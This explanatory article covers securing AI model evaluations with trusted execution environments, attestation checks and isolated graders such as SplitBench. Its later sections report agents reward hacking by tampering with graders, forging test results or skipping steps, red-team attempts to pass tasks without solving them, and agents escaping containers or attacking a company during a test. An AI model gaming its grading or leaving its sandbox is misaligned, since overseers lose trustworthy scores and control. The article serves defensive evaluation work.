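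Many of the projects were academic prototypes, and 95 of the 115 used Intel's older SGX technology, so the figure does not directly estimate the rate for evaluation systems. But excluding the academic projects raises the success rate only from 9% to 12%. Most of the causes the researchers could identify were mundane. One Microsoft framework could be reproduced only in a folder with the same path as on the developers' build server. Another project's instructions named a different operating system from the one used for the official release. Versions of two common server programs generated a new certificate during every build and stored it among the measured files. Tools made for reproducible building seem to help, since three of the seven non-academic projects that used them succeeded, compared with 5% of those with no specified build system.

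The same problem arose when Trask and colleagues evaluated a Google model in a TEE on Google Cloud. Google had published the source code and reference values for the guest operating system, but outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds because the build process used private signing keys as inputs. The project also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, so the evaluator had to trust Google on both points.

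Trask and colleagues point out that only one person needs to rebuild the software and publish a mismatch to expose a substitution. Bicakci proposes recording the approved values in a public log before the run, so that the operator can't later change its account of what the parties approved.

Another approach is to run the build itself in a TEE. *Kettle* (2026) describes a system that records where a program came from and puts the hash of that record into the attestation report of the machine that built it. The evaluator can then accept the program without compiling it again. The evaluator must still recognise the build system by its measurement, so *Kettle* makes its base image reproducible. The evaluator then needs to rebuild only that image instead of every program, but must rely on TEE hardware for the build as well as the run.

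Trask and colleagues note that the lowest layer, the processor firmware, is closed-source, so a customer cannot rebuild it and has to trust the chip maker. They consider this tolerable because every user of a chip has the same firmware and an operator cannot alter it to target one evaluation.

### Types of TEE and whom to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A flaw in any part of it can undo the protection, and a smaller base is easier to check. Types of TEE differ in how large this base is and who supplies its parts.

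| Type | What it isolates | Main parts of the trusted computing base | Whom one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One process, or part of a program | Processor, Intel's firmware and signing programs, the protected code | Intel and the authors of the protected code |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Processor, Intel's TDX module and signing programs, virtual firmware, guest operating system, harness | Intel, the suppliers of the guest software, and often the cloud company |
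| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Processor, AMD's firmware, virtual firmware, guest operating system, harness | AMD, the suppliers of the guest software, and often the cloud company |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A separate virtual machine split off from a rented one | AWS's hardware and Nitro Hypervisor, guest operating system, harness | AWS and the suppliers of the guest software |

SGX has the smallest trusted computing base because it excludes even the guest's operating system, but developers generally have to divide a program into protected and unprotected parts. Schnabl and colleagues also say that limited memory made machine learning difficult on such process-based TEEs. A confidential virtual machine, as in TDX or SEV-SNP, runs an existing harness largely unchanged, but the evaluator also has to check its guest operating system. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving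 the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) treats TDX and SEV-SNP as the two mature options of this kind. If the model runs on a graphics processor, that chip needs its own attestation.

Nitro Enclaves let AWS customers split an isolated virtual machine off from one they rent. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) explains that an enclave reserves part of the rented machine's processor and memory, and communicates with that machine only through a virtual socket, a direct software connection between the two. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists separate measurements for the whole image, the kernel and the applications. The Nitro Hypervisor generates and signs the attestation report.

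The arrangement keeps out an operator who administers the rented machine, but not AWS. Trask and colleagues trust TEEs because they assume the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude. AWS fills both roles on Nitro, so Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro out of their comparison.

Sources disagree about whether Nitro encrypts memory. Schnabl and colleagues, who built their prototype on it, list full memory encryption among its protections. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at a company that builds on TEEs, states that Nitro has none. The answer matters more to someone who fears a thief in the data centre than to someone who distrusts AWS, because AWS's hypervisor enforces the isolation in either case.

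TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to remove the cloud company from the trusted computing base, but customers of cloud services often still have to trust it. Eisoldt and colleagues examined five services from Azure, AWS and Google in early 2025, and none let customers verify everything in the trusted computing base. Google's virtual firmware was closed-source, so customers could compare its measurement only with a value Google published. AWS's firmware was open and reproducible, but the measurement did not cover the operating system, and an AWS tool modified the customer's image before launch.

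On Azure's confidential virtual machines, a closed-source Microsoft layer requested the hardware's report once at start-up and stored it, so evaluators could not insert their own nonce. According to the more recent forum post, Microsoft has published the layer's source code but offers no reproducible build. A host that controls unverified firmware could in principle use it to access the run. The TEE still prevents many of the cloud company's employees and systems from altering a score, but an evaluator who wants to exclude the company completely has to check what the service measures.

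### Checking the report for the 500-question run

Suppose the example run uses a TDX virtual machine at a cloud company that publishes a reference value for its virtual firmware. The model owner has already sent the encrypted weights, and the harness has hashed them. Before sending the 500 questions, the evaluator sends a nonce and asks for an attestation report. The fields below follow the TDX reports described by Cheng and colleagues and by *Proof of Cloud* (2025). The values are invented, the hashes are again cut to four characters, and the version number is simplified.

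| Field | Expected | Received | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates, back to Intel's root | Valid, none revoked | Valid, none revoked | Continue. With an invalid signature, anyone could have written the report |
| Guest's 64 bytes: hash of the nonce and the harness's public key | 5a0d | 5a0d | Continue. The report is new, and the key belongs to this TEE |
| Security version of Intel's components | 7 or higher | 8 | Continue. Below 7, wait until the host has updated the machine |
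| Debug setting | Off | Off | Continue. If it is on, refuse, because the host may be able to inspect the memory |
| MRTD: virtual firmware | 3f92 | 3f92 | Continue, relying on the cloud company's published value |
| RTMR0: firmware configuration | c08a | c08a | Continue |
| RTMR1: kernel, start-up files and options | 71de | 71de | Continue |
| RTMR2: harness with its grader | a4b7 | e930 | Stop. Do not send the questions |
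| RTMR3: hash of the weights | 0c65 | 0c65 | Disregard this match, because an unapproved harness recorded it |

The evaluator does not send the questions, so the failed check takes some time but reveals nothing secret. The mismatch does not show what is wrong with the harness. The operator may have loaded a lenient grader or compiled the right source with a newer library. With a reproducible build, the operator can hand over the source of the version it used. The evaluator compiles it, confirms that the result gives e930, and compares the two versions line by line. If the only difference is a harmless library update, both sides can approve the new value and start again.

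The last row shows why the order of the checks matters. The weights' hash matches the expected value, but the harness recorded it, and a tampered harness could record the approved hash while running different weights. Each measurement is only as reliable as the software that made it, so a match counts only if everything loaded earlier also matches. Likewise, a match in RTMR1 doesn't count if the virtual firmware is not what the cloud company claims.

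Evaluators also need to know what each register covers on their system. Cheng and colleagues place the start-up files and options in RTMR1, together with the kernel, and treat RTMR3 as reserved. Eisoldt and colleagues place the start-up files and options in RTMR2 and allow applications to use RTMR3. Some measurements also don't identify the software that ran. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, which covers attestation of ordinary rented machines, explains that the two values for the earliest start-up code always stay constant so that AWS can update the code. A match on those values therefore doesn't show which version ran. Nitro Enclaves started in debug mode report zeros for all measurements, so they fail any comparison with real expected values.

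### Hashes, anchors and TEEs compared

A run in a TEE still needs the anchored log, because the operator can still withhold the results or cut the run short. The table's TEE column assumes that somebody has checked the attestation report, that the harness signs its log with a key created inside the TEE, and that the hardware works as its maker intends. The measurements describe only what the machine loaded, not what happened to the software later.

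| Act | Hashes alone | Anchored hashes | TEE with attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the log afterwards | Detected only if the editor does not recompute the hashes | Detected, if the edit comes after the anchoring | Not prevented, but the signature no longer matches |
| Swapping the model before the run | Detected only if the recorded hash is that of the model that ran | The same, since anchoring does not make a false record true | Detected, if the measured harness hashes the weights and someone compares the result with the agreed hash |
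| Altering memory during the run | Not detected | Not detected | Prevented for the host |
| Reading the questions | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented for the host; also for the operator and the model owner, if the approved software cannot pass the questions on |
| Switching the machine off | Not prevented; the log may lack a closing entry | Not prevented; an anchored opening entry shows that a run began | Not prevented |

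## Deciding whom the run must be protected from

A TEE takes work to set up and check, and many evaluations don't need one. Whether to use one depends on who would gain from a false score and what they can reach. An employee who can edit files after the run is a smaller problem than a cloud company that controls the machine. A TEE alone does not stop an AI agent that can change its own grading.

Whom to protect the run from also depends on who will read the score. A company that tests its own model to guide its engineers gains nothing by falsifying the result. If it shows a regulator the score from the same run, the regulator has reason to suspect that the company falsified it.

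### Someone who edits the records later

Anchored hashes are enough against people who get access only after the run, such as an employee who wants an old score to look better or an intruder who reaches the file store. A TEE would add little against them, since a signature made inside it reveals the same edits that the anchor does.

All this assumes that the operator ran an honest test and recorded it truthfully. A reader who doubts that needs a different protection.

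### An operator with a stake in the score

The simplest protection against a self-interested operator is for the evaluator to take its place. If anyone can download the model's weights, the evaluator can run the test on its own machines, which Trask and colleagues call trivial. This removes both the operator and the cloud company from the run and keeps the questions secret, but it doesn't help a reader who distrusts the evaluator.

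Such a reader can ask a second organisation to repeat the test, if both the weights and the questions are available. A rerun exposes large falsifications but not small ones, because scores also vary between honest runs. Houlamy and colleagues had two coding agents attempt the same 180 tasks twice under the same grading system. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 118 tasks in the first run and 125 in the second, a difference of 3.9 percentage points. In another pair of runs, with a different grading system, its totals differed by only one task. An operator who adds two or three percentage points therefore has a good chance of escaping notice if the reader orders only one rerun.

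Repeating only the grading takes less work than repeating the whole run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a check that applies a benchmark's own grader to the saved outputs and compares the result with the recorded score. The check requires the saved record of each attempt, access to the grader's code, and outputs that the grader can read offline, but not the model's weights. In the 500-question example, it would expose an operator who marked 30 wrong answers as right, but not one who changed the answers or tested a specially tuned variant of the model.

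A TEE is for runs where none of these options is available. If the model owner will not release its weights and the evaluator will not release its questions, no third party can repeat the test, and the evaluator can't run it alone. Attestation then lets both sides check the harness before they send anything. The machine should preferably be in a data centre that the operator doesn't control, since TEEs protect less well against someone who can open the computer.

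### A curious or hostile host

Ordinary security software can't stop a malicious host from leaking the questions or changing the score. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, point out that prompt filters, output classifiers and sandboxes run above the hypervisor, so anyone who controls the hypervisor can bypass them. Cryptographic methods that compute on hidden data would protect against the host without special hardware. But Forough and colleagues put the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them impractical for interactive use of models with billions of parameters.

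On a rented machine, a TEE is the minimum protection that stops a hostile host. Some rented machines don't need one. If the weights and the questions are both public, a curious host learns nothing it couldn't download, and rerunning the evaluation at another cloud company would reveal a large change to the score.

A TEE around the model and the harness does not cover a database or search service that an agent uses on another server. Forough and colleagues warn that a compromised cloud operator could silently alter what a tool returns. An agent might then fail a task because it received false data, or pass because the data contained the answer. The evaluator can put the service inside the TEE, give it a TEE of its own, or leave it out of the test.

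### An agent that interferes with its own grading

The fourth possible adversary is the model under test, if it works as an agent. It can sometimes get credit for a task without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts such behaviour into six classes:

- using answers or clues that the task did not mean to provide
- tampering with the code or state that determines the score
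- skipping required steps and faking their results
- exploiting weaknesses in how the grader reads outputs
- tailoring the work to the visible checks
- disrupting the evaluation to avoid a bad score

How often agents do this varies widely between models. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

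| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The rates are very uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models could easily change, but the gap between the top and the bottom could not. The rates also cover more than false scores. Faisal says the test counts several kinds of cheating, including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. An agent that deletes another team's files to free up disk space has misbehaved, but it may not have corrupted a measurement.

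According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan recommends a cheating rate very close to zero because agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day. In a test of 180 tasks with similar opportunities, a model that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat on one or two tasks on average, and a model that cheats 62.8% of the time would cheat on about 113.

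It is less clear whether the problem will grow. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, warns that more capable models may also become better at finding new ways to cheat. Several of the newest models on the tracker have the lowest rates, which is some reason for optimism. But Thaman, who found rates from 0% to 13.9% in 13 older models, also found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Evaluators use hard tasks to find a model's limits, so a low rate on easy tasks is weak reassurance.

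Looking for cheating after a run helps but can miss cases. NIST used an AI tool to search records of earlier evaluations and had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported, but it acknowledges that the tool may have missed others. Changing the test environment can prevent some cheating. In Thaman's experiments, simple changes such as giving the agent access to fewer files cut the exploit rate by 87.7% without lowering the success rate.

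### Why a shared TEE does not help

Suppose an operator puts the agent, the tests and the grader together in one confidential virtual machine. The hardware keeps the host out, and the attestation report correctly lists the approved harness. The agent then changes something the grader relies on. The processor doesn't block the change, because it comes from software already inside the protected area. The harness records a false pass and signs it with its protected key. An outsider who checks the report and the signature finds both valid.

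The measurements describe what the machine loaded, so they don't reveal later tampering by the agent. A stricter sandbox doesn't necessarily prevent it either. Houlamy and colleagues argue that the documented attacks on grading use access that the benchmark itself grants, for example by running the grader where the agent has worked. Putting the whole setup inside a better sandbox or a TEE leaves that access in place.

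### Keeping the answers away from the agent's code

The remedy is to divide the evaluation so that the agent's code never runs where the verdict is decided. This is harder than stopping the agent before grading starts, because most coding tests have to run the agent's code. SplitBench, the grading framework that Houlamy and colleagues presented in November 2026, therefore separates working on the task, running the result and judging it.

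One SplitBench task asks an agent to extend a small programming language so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter, "ace". SplitBench grades the task as follows.

1. The agent works in its own environment, where it can try out its code as often as it likes.
2. After the agent stops, SplitBench copies the files it changed, but only from the folders where its work belongs. It ignores changes elsewhere.
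3. SplitBench places those files on a fresh copy of the original environment, which has no network access.
4. A trusted grader outside that environment sends in the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` without the expected answer.
5. A small program called an adapter runs the expression through the agent's code and returns whatever comes out.
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the permitted format and size.
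7. The grader compares the reply with "ace" and decides whether the test passes.

The agent's code may take over the whole environment in steps 3 to 5, including the adapter. A false report that the test passed would achieve nothing, because the grader accepts only values and compares them itself. To pass, the code has to return "ace", and for a well-designed test the only practical way to do that is to solve the task. Each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, gets a fresh environment, so one test can't affect the next. The grading code can be public, since only the hidden test data and a random seed for each run have to stay secret.

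Other harnesses separate some of these activities but not all. The table draws on the comparison by Houlamy and colleagues.

| Harness | Where the agent's code runs during grading | What the verdict still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Usually the sandbox where the agent worked, although the scorer itself runs outside | Files, tools and processes that the agent left there |
| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container with the agent's changes added | A test log written where the agent's code runs |
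| METR Task Standard | The agent's container | Separate user accounts inside that container |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent's machine | The state in which the agent left the machine |
| Harbor with a shared container, as in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The agent's container | The state in which the agent left the container |
| Harbor with a separate verifier, as in DeepSWE v1.1 | A separate environment with the agent's changes added | Any files the agent added |
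| Harbor with the Rewardkit Worker | The grader's container, under a restricted user account | File permissions that protect the answers, and each task author's choices |
| SplitBench | A fresh environment for each test or group of tests | The returned values, which a grader elsewhere checks |

Houlamy and colleagues conclude that only SplitBench prevents three kinds of attack by design: false reports from the agent's code, interference between tests, and outputs crafted to break the grader. SplitBench is their own system, but others can check where the code runs in each system they compare. The field is still changing. Harbor's developers proposed the Rewardkit Worker only in October 2026, and Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it.

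Keeping the grader away from the agent until it has finished is a weaker measure than running the grader in a separate place. *Claw-Eval* (2026) describes a harness that adds its grading scripts and reference answers only after the agent has stopped. The agent can't read them while it works, but the scripts still run in the container it used. The harness partly compensates by also checking logs of the requests that outside services received.

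### How well SplitBench works

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in the benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and DeepSWE v1.1, which tests longer software projects. AI agents did the conversions and reviewed each other's work. Conversion succeeded for 180 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. Fourteen of the other 22 didn't fit the design, for instance because they required a running service or set a speed target. The remaining eight failed for reasons such as size.

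The converted tasks produce almost the same grades as the originals. The two graders agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons on the same files. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes, and in 12 it had used test files that the agent had changed or added. The last involved a program that behaved differently from one run to the next. The 98.7% excludes one conversion error, which affected two tasks, because SplitBench rejected the files and so produced no grade to compare.

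The security results come from two sets of attacks. An agent prepared one set, 429 attacks on the tasks' grading, while converting the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of these attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected all its prepared attacks. The result for the original graders is more informative, because it shows that more than half of these attacks worked against graders in actual use.

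In the second, harder set, Claude Opus 5.5 was told to get a pass on each converted task without solving it. In the worst case, where Claude could read all the grading code but not the expected answers, SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 completed attempts (75%). When Claude knew only the general design, SplitBench rejected 117 of 139 (84%).

Cheats had a pass rate of 25%, but none of the 42 worst-case passes came through a flaw in SplitBench itself. In 33, the original tests were too loose and accepted work that did not solve the task. Five relied on answers that were already public. In three, the agent's code produced the right replies without the feature the task required, and one came from a conversion error. Across both levels of knowledge, loose tests let attacks through on 34 of the 180 tasks. Neither a TEE nor separating the grader from the agent can correct a test that checks the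 wrong thing.

The protection and the evidence for it also have gaps. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench still accepts the pass-or-fail results that the original benchmark's test runner reports for older features. The agent's code could forge these results because it runs in the same environment as the test runner. SplitBench checks the new feature by value, so a forged report alone isn't enough to pass. The attacking model's safeguards stopped 53 of its 360 attempts, usually before it had built anything, so an attacker without such safeguards might do better.

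### When the grader needs a TEE of its own

SplitBench assumes that its environments stay isolated from one another. It uses Docker containers, which share the host's operating system kernel, so an agent that breaks out of one may be able to take over the machine. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents have escaped from containers and found new flaws in virtual machines, and they rely on developers to fix such flaws. Their experiment did not test this assumption, because they told the attacking agent not to try to escape. The risk is real. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test before release carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported.

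SplitBench's grader is an ordinary process on the host. An agent that controlled the host could read the expected answers from memory or change a fail to a pass. A dishonest cloud company would have the same powers, and a TEE takes them away. This is the argument for putting the grader in its own confidential virtual machine, separate from the agent and its code. The evaluator would send the expected answers and the random seed, encrypted for that machine, only after checking its attestation report. An agent that took over the host could still switch the grader off, but it should not be able to read the answers or alter the verdict.

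This combination is an inference from the two designs, and nobody appears to have published a test of it. It would also leave some attacks open. The grader has to read whatever the agent's code returns, so a bug in that step could let an attack into the TEE. During the conversions, a reviewing agent found a related fault, in which a reply from the agent's code could use up all the host's memory. SplitBench now limits the memory of every grader.

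An agent that controls the host could also break the rules of the test without tampering with the grader. For example, the host enforces the ban on network access. If the agent lifted that ban, it could get the right values from a forbidden service, and the grader would correctly mark them as right. Protecting the grader therefore keeps the answers secret and the comparison accurate, but it can't guarantee that the agent worked under the agreed conditions.

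A second computer may provide the same protection at lower cost. If the grader runs on a separate machine that accepts only short replies in a fixed format, an agent that takes over the first machine still has to break into the second. This is enough when the evaluator runs the second machine or trusts whoever does. The case for a TEE is strongest when the reader distrusts both the agent and the operator. SplitBench does not restrain the operator, who runs the grader and chooses the random seed.

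### Five evaluations and the protection each needs

Some results are easy to check without trusting anyone's hardware. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write mathematics in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Its harness takes only the submitted proof files from the agent and puts them in a clean copy of the workspace. One program checks that the agent has proved the original statement from permitted axioms, and a second, independent program checks the proof again. A reader who has the files can repeat these checks, so it hardly matters who ran them first.

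The table applies these considerations to five evaluations. An anchored log is worth having in all of them because it costs so little.

| Evaluation | Main adversary | Least protection that is enough | Is a TEE worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with downloadable weights answers 500 public questions for a public ranking | An operator who wants a high place | Anchored log with all the answers, and a rerun by another organisation | No. Anyone can repeat the test, although one rerun may miss a small change |
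| An agent writes machine-checkable proofs of public theorems | The agent | Proof checking in a clean workspace, and publication of the proof files | No. Readers can check the proofs themselves |
| An independent evaluator tests a coding agent on its own machines | The agent | Separate environments for work, tests and judging, with the grader on a second machine if the agent is good at hacking | Usually not. The evaluator is also the operator and the host |
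| A proprietary model answers 500 secret questions on a rented server | The model owner, the operator and the host | TEE with attestation, which both sides check before sending weights or questions | Yes. Neither side will release what an independent rerun needs |
| A developer tests its own hacking agent on its own servers, and a regulator relies on the score | The operator and the agent | TEE for the model and harness, separate test environments, and a grader in a second TEE or on the regulator's machine | Yes, but the design needs testing first, and the developer's physical access to the servers remains a risk |

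## Carrying out an attested evaluation, step by step

An attested evaluation has ten steps, six of which come before the model answers its first question. Some mistakes stop the run and only cause a delay. Others need more care because they leave a valid signature on a statement that proves less than the parties think.

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, designed a system that covers the whole sequence. It has three protocols, each of which runs in a TEE:

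- **Prepare** is optional. It makes a smaller copy of the model by quantising it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits.
- **AttestableAudit** tests the model and publishes the result.
- **Inference** lets a later user put questions to the model and check that it is the audited one.

Each protocol ends with an attestation, which they write as A with the inputs to the left of an arrow and the outputs to the right. The central one is

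A_(M,AC+AD→R)

where M is the model, AC the audit code, AD the audit dataset and R the result. It means that a TEE ran this code with these data on this model and got this result. The inputs appear only as hashes, so the attestation can be public while the weights and questions stay secret. In the 500-question example, M is the owner's weights, AC the harness with its grader, AD the questions with their expected answers, and R the score of 300. If the audit uses the smaller copy, M_q replaces M.

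The design has six security goals.

| Goal | Meaning | How the design pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| G1: model verifiability | The attestation identifies the model | The TEE hashes the model it has decrypted |
| G2: audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the audit | The TEE hashes the audit code and data |
| G3: confidentiality | Neither the weights nor the audit data leak | Both sides encrypt their files for a key created in the TEE |
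| G4: transparency | Outsiders can inspect the set-up | The image, build scripts and hashes are public |
| G5: statelessness | Nothing from one user's session remains for the next | Each session gets a new TEE with empty memory and no permanent storage |
| G6: output verifiability | A user can check where an answer came from | Every answer has its own attestation |

### Step 1: agree on the code, the questions and the scoring rule

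The two sides first decide how much of their code to show each other. Trask and colleagues used PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined. With PySyft, each side uploads its code, redacted if necessary, and both approve it before the run. In the Cambridge design, the evaluator shares its code and questions only with a regulator. This keeps the test secret, but the model owner must rely on the sandbox in step 7 to stop unseen code from leaking the weights.

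If the scoring rule is vague, the same run can support two different scores. When Schnabl and colleagues tested a model in their TEE on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 51.4%. Leaving out replies with no readable answer raises the score to 57.4%. They also skipped prompts too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Either score could have a valid attestation, so the parties need to agree in advance on how to treat unreadable replies and overlong prompts. A percentage published without the number of questions it is based on is a warning sign.

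### Rehearsing with a mock model

Errors are hard to fix inside a TEE because it hides each side's files from the people trying to find the fault. A rehearsal with harmless stand-ins for those files catches many errors earlier. ManaTEE's *Trusted LLM Model Evaluation Example* shows how to run such a rehearsal with lm-evaluation-harness, a public tool for running many standard tests on language models. ManaTEE is an open-source framework that began at TikTok in 2024 and runs evaluations on Intel or AMD hardware.

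In the first stage, the evaluation script runs on a mock model, so everyone can see how the process works. In the second, the script runs on the real model in a TEE, and the user downloads the results with an attestation report. PySyft similarly lets each side upload a fake model or benchmark for the other to develop against. Anthropic and UK AISI tested PySyft in 2024 with a public model and public data, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

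The ManaTEE example also contains a common mistake. Its script fixes the version of the harness but requests the model and test data only by name. It also allows code that comes with the datasets to run. If a publisher changed the model or data files, the same script would run a different test. This matters little in a tutorial with a public model, but a real evaluation should specify a version or hash for every download. Otherwise, nobody would notice the change unless the harness recorded hashes of what it loaded and somebody compared them between runs.

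### Step 2: build and publish the image

The image is the file that contains the operating system and programs the TEE will start. The main decision is whether to include the harness. If the image contains it, the processor measures it at launch, but every correction to the harness then requires a new image and a new approved measurement. Schnabl and colleagues instead use a general public image that receives the audit code, questions and weights later and hashes them itself, so one image can serve many audits. This also saves memory on their hardware, where a file stored in the image can take up several times its own size.

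People who build images sometimes leave an important file out of the measurement. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for attesting facts about machine-learning models in Intel SGX. The system uses Gramine, a tool that runs ordinary programs in SGX and classes the files they may open as "trusted" or "allowed". Gramine includes the hash of a trusted file in the measurement and checks the file on access, but it lets the program open an allowed file without any check. If the question file is listed as allowed, the host can replace it without changing the measurement. The attestation report will still look correct, so the evaluator has to read the configuration file to find the mistake.

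### Steps 3 and 4: launch the image and create a key

Either side can rent the machine, since the image gives the renter no access to the run. The parties also have to decide whether to run the evaluation on one kind of TEE or several. Schnabl and colleagues point out that using several lets readers decide later which maker's attestation to trust. But each machine receives the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any of them could leak both. The extra machines make more sense for a public model with a disputed score than for a valuable secret model.

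After a rehearsal, it is easy to leave debug mode on. The attestation report includes this setting, so the next check catches the mistake.

Once the image is running, it creates a private key sk and a public key pk, and the hardware attests to pk:

A = ({pk}, PCR, σ)

PCR stands for the measurements of the image, and σ for the signature over the measurements and the key. The key pair must be new at every launch. If the developers stored a private key in the public image, anyone could extract it and decrypt the weights, even though the attestation would still be valid. A reader can detect this mistake if the same public key appears in the reports of two launches.

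The TEE should sign its results with a key used for nothing else. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of single model answers and forbids any other use of the signing key, so that any signature from that key can only be for such a record.

### Steps 5 and 6: check the report and release the secrets

The model owner and the evaluator each compare the report with the values they expect, and neither should rely on the other's check. If everything matches, the owner sends the weights.

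1. The owner's software uses pk to produce a random key k and a sealed copy of k, which only the holder of sk can open.
2. It encrypts the weights with k.
3. It sends the sealed key and the encrypted weights to the TEE.
4. The TEE opens the sealed key with sk and decrypts the weights.

The evaluator does the same for the audit code and questions with its own key, so neither side can read the other's files. Two layers of encryption are necessary because public-key methods suit short messages, while model weights take up many gigabytes. To save time on the rented machine, an owner with a very large model could encrypt and upload the file in advance, then send only the sealed key after the check.

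Confusing the keys is an easy mistake to detect. In the published listing of the audit protocol, the TEE mistakenly opens the model owner's sealed key twice and never opens the evaluator's. A programmer who copied the listing exactly would notice immediately, because the questions would not decrypt. Releasing a key before the checks are complete is more dangerous, because the run continues normally and nobody can take the weights back. The only trace may be the order of events in the owner's log.

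Once both uploads have arrived, the TEE can sign their hashes before the test begins. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that commits to private inputs this way and refers to the commitment in its later proofs. Each party can then confirm that the run used the files it sent. The paper says the hashes reveal nothing about the inputs, but short questions still need a random string added before hashing.

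### Step 7: run the untrusted parts in a sandbox

The evaluator's code and the model owner's code now run in the same TEE, and either could be malicious. In the Cambridge design, the program that manages the run puts them in a sandbox so that they can't interfere with the program or alter the hashes it has taken. The model owner's code doesn't need a sandbox if it is public, because it can then be part of the attested image.

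The parties have to decide what may leave the sandbox. Schnabl and colleagues allow only one overall result. The number of right answers to 500 questions has 501 possible values, or about 9 bits of information, so dishonest audit code could leak almost nothing about the weights. If the code may also return the full text of every answer, the evaluator can check individual marks, but dishonest code can hide more stolen data in the text. An open network connection would defeat the sandbox. The parties can check for one during the rehearsal by running a small test program that tries to contact an outside server.

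Data on an ordinary disk are another weak point, because the host can change a file after the TEE has hashed it but before the harness reads it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe two solutions. The simpler one is to load the whole dataset into protected memory, hash it there and use that copy. For a dataset too large for this, their software hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the hashes together:

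MSH = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(d_n‖n)

Here d_i is the i-th record, and the multiplication takes place in a finite field, a number system of fixed size. The product doesn't depend on the order in which the program reads the records, which suits training on randomly chosen examples. Including each record's number in its hash makes it possible to detect whether the host has swapped two records.

The second method takes longer. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan reports that, in tests on language models, proofs of evaluation added 0.12% to 2.60% to the running time with the data in memory and 0.17% to 10.11% with the data on disk. The example's 500 text questions fit easily in memory, so the simpler method is the better choice there.

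### Step 8: sign a statement that includes the result

The signed statement has to cover everything that could change the score. In *Laminator*, Duddu and colleagues include hashes of the model, the test data and the resulting metric in a proof of evaluation. Producing the proof added at most 0.35% to the running time, but they tested only small models, which SGX can run at a reasonable speed. Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the method to language models on Intel TDX. Their proof also includes a hash of the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model works with, and, if the run uses a graphics processor, an attestation from that processor.

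A programmer can easily sign the inputs and forget the result. Schnabl and colleagues write that their attestation binds the model and the audit to the result, R, but their listing passes only the hashes of the model and the audit to the signing function, then publishes R separately. If a programmer copied this, the operator could change the result from 300 to 340 and the attestation would still be valid. Unlike the mix-up of sealed keys, this error causes no failure during the run. Changing one digit of the result and checking whether verification fails will expose it.

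ManaTEE's documentation is unclear on the same point. The tutorial describes a field in the attestation report, `eat_nonce`, as the hash of the output file. *ManaTEE*, an article by Sun and Choi on TikTok's developer site, describes it as a hash of the model. Of the two, only a hash of the output file protects the score. A reader can check which description is right by hashing the downloaded file and comparing the result with the value in the report. Neither hash is a random number from the person checking the report, although the field's name suggests one. Tsyrulnikov warns that a value chosen by the TEE gives no protection against replay, so the evaluator needs some other way to check that a report is new.

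### Steps 9 and 10: publish the proof and let a reader check it

The parties can show the proof to one regulator or put it in a public log. Schnabl and colleagues chose a public log, where anyone can find the result, the attestation and the relevant hashes. They also published the image and its build scripts so readers can reproduce the measurement.

Chantasantitam and colleagues have the reader check the signature first, then the nonce, then the measurements of the image, the processor's TEE software and any graphics processor. Finally, the reader compares the hashes of the inputs with the agreed files and the hash of the result with the published score.

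A report on the verification should list the expected value for each field and where that value came from, because many readers will be tempted to stop after checking the signature. If the report can't list these, the reader has checked only part of the proof.

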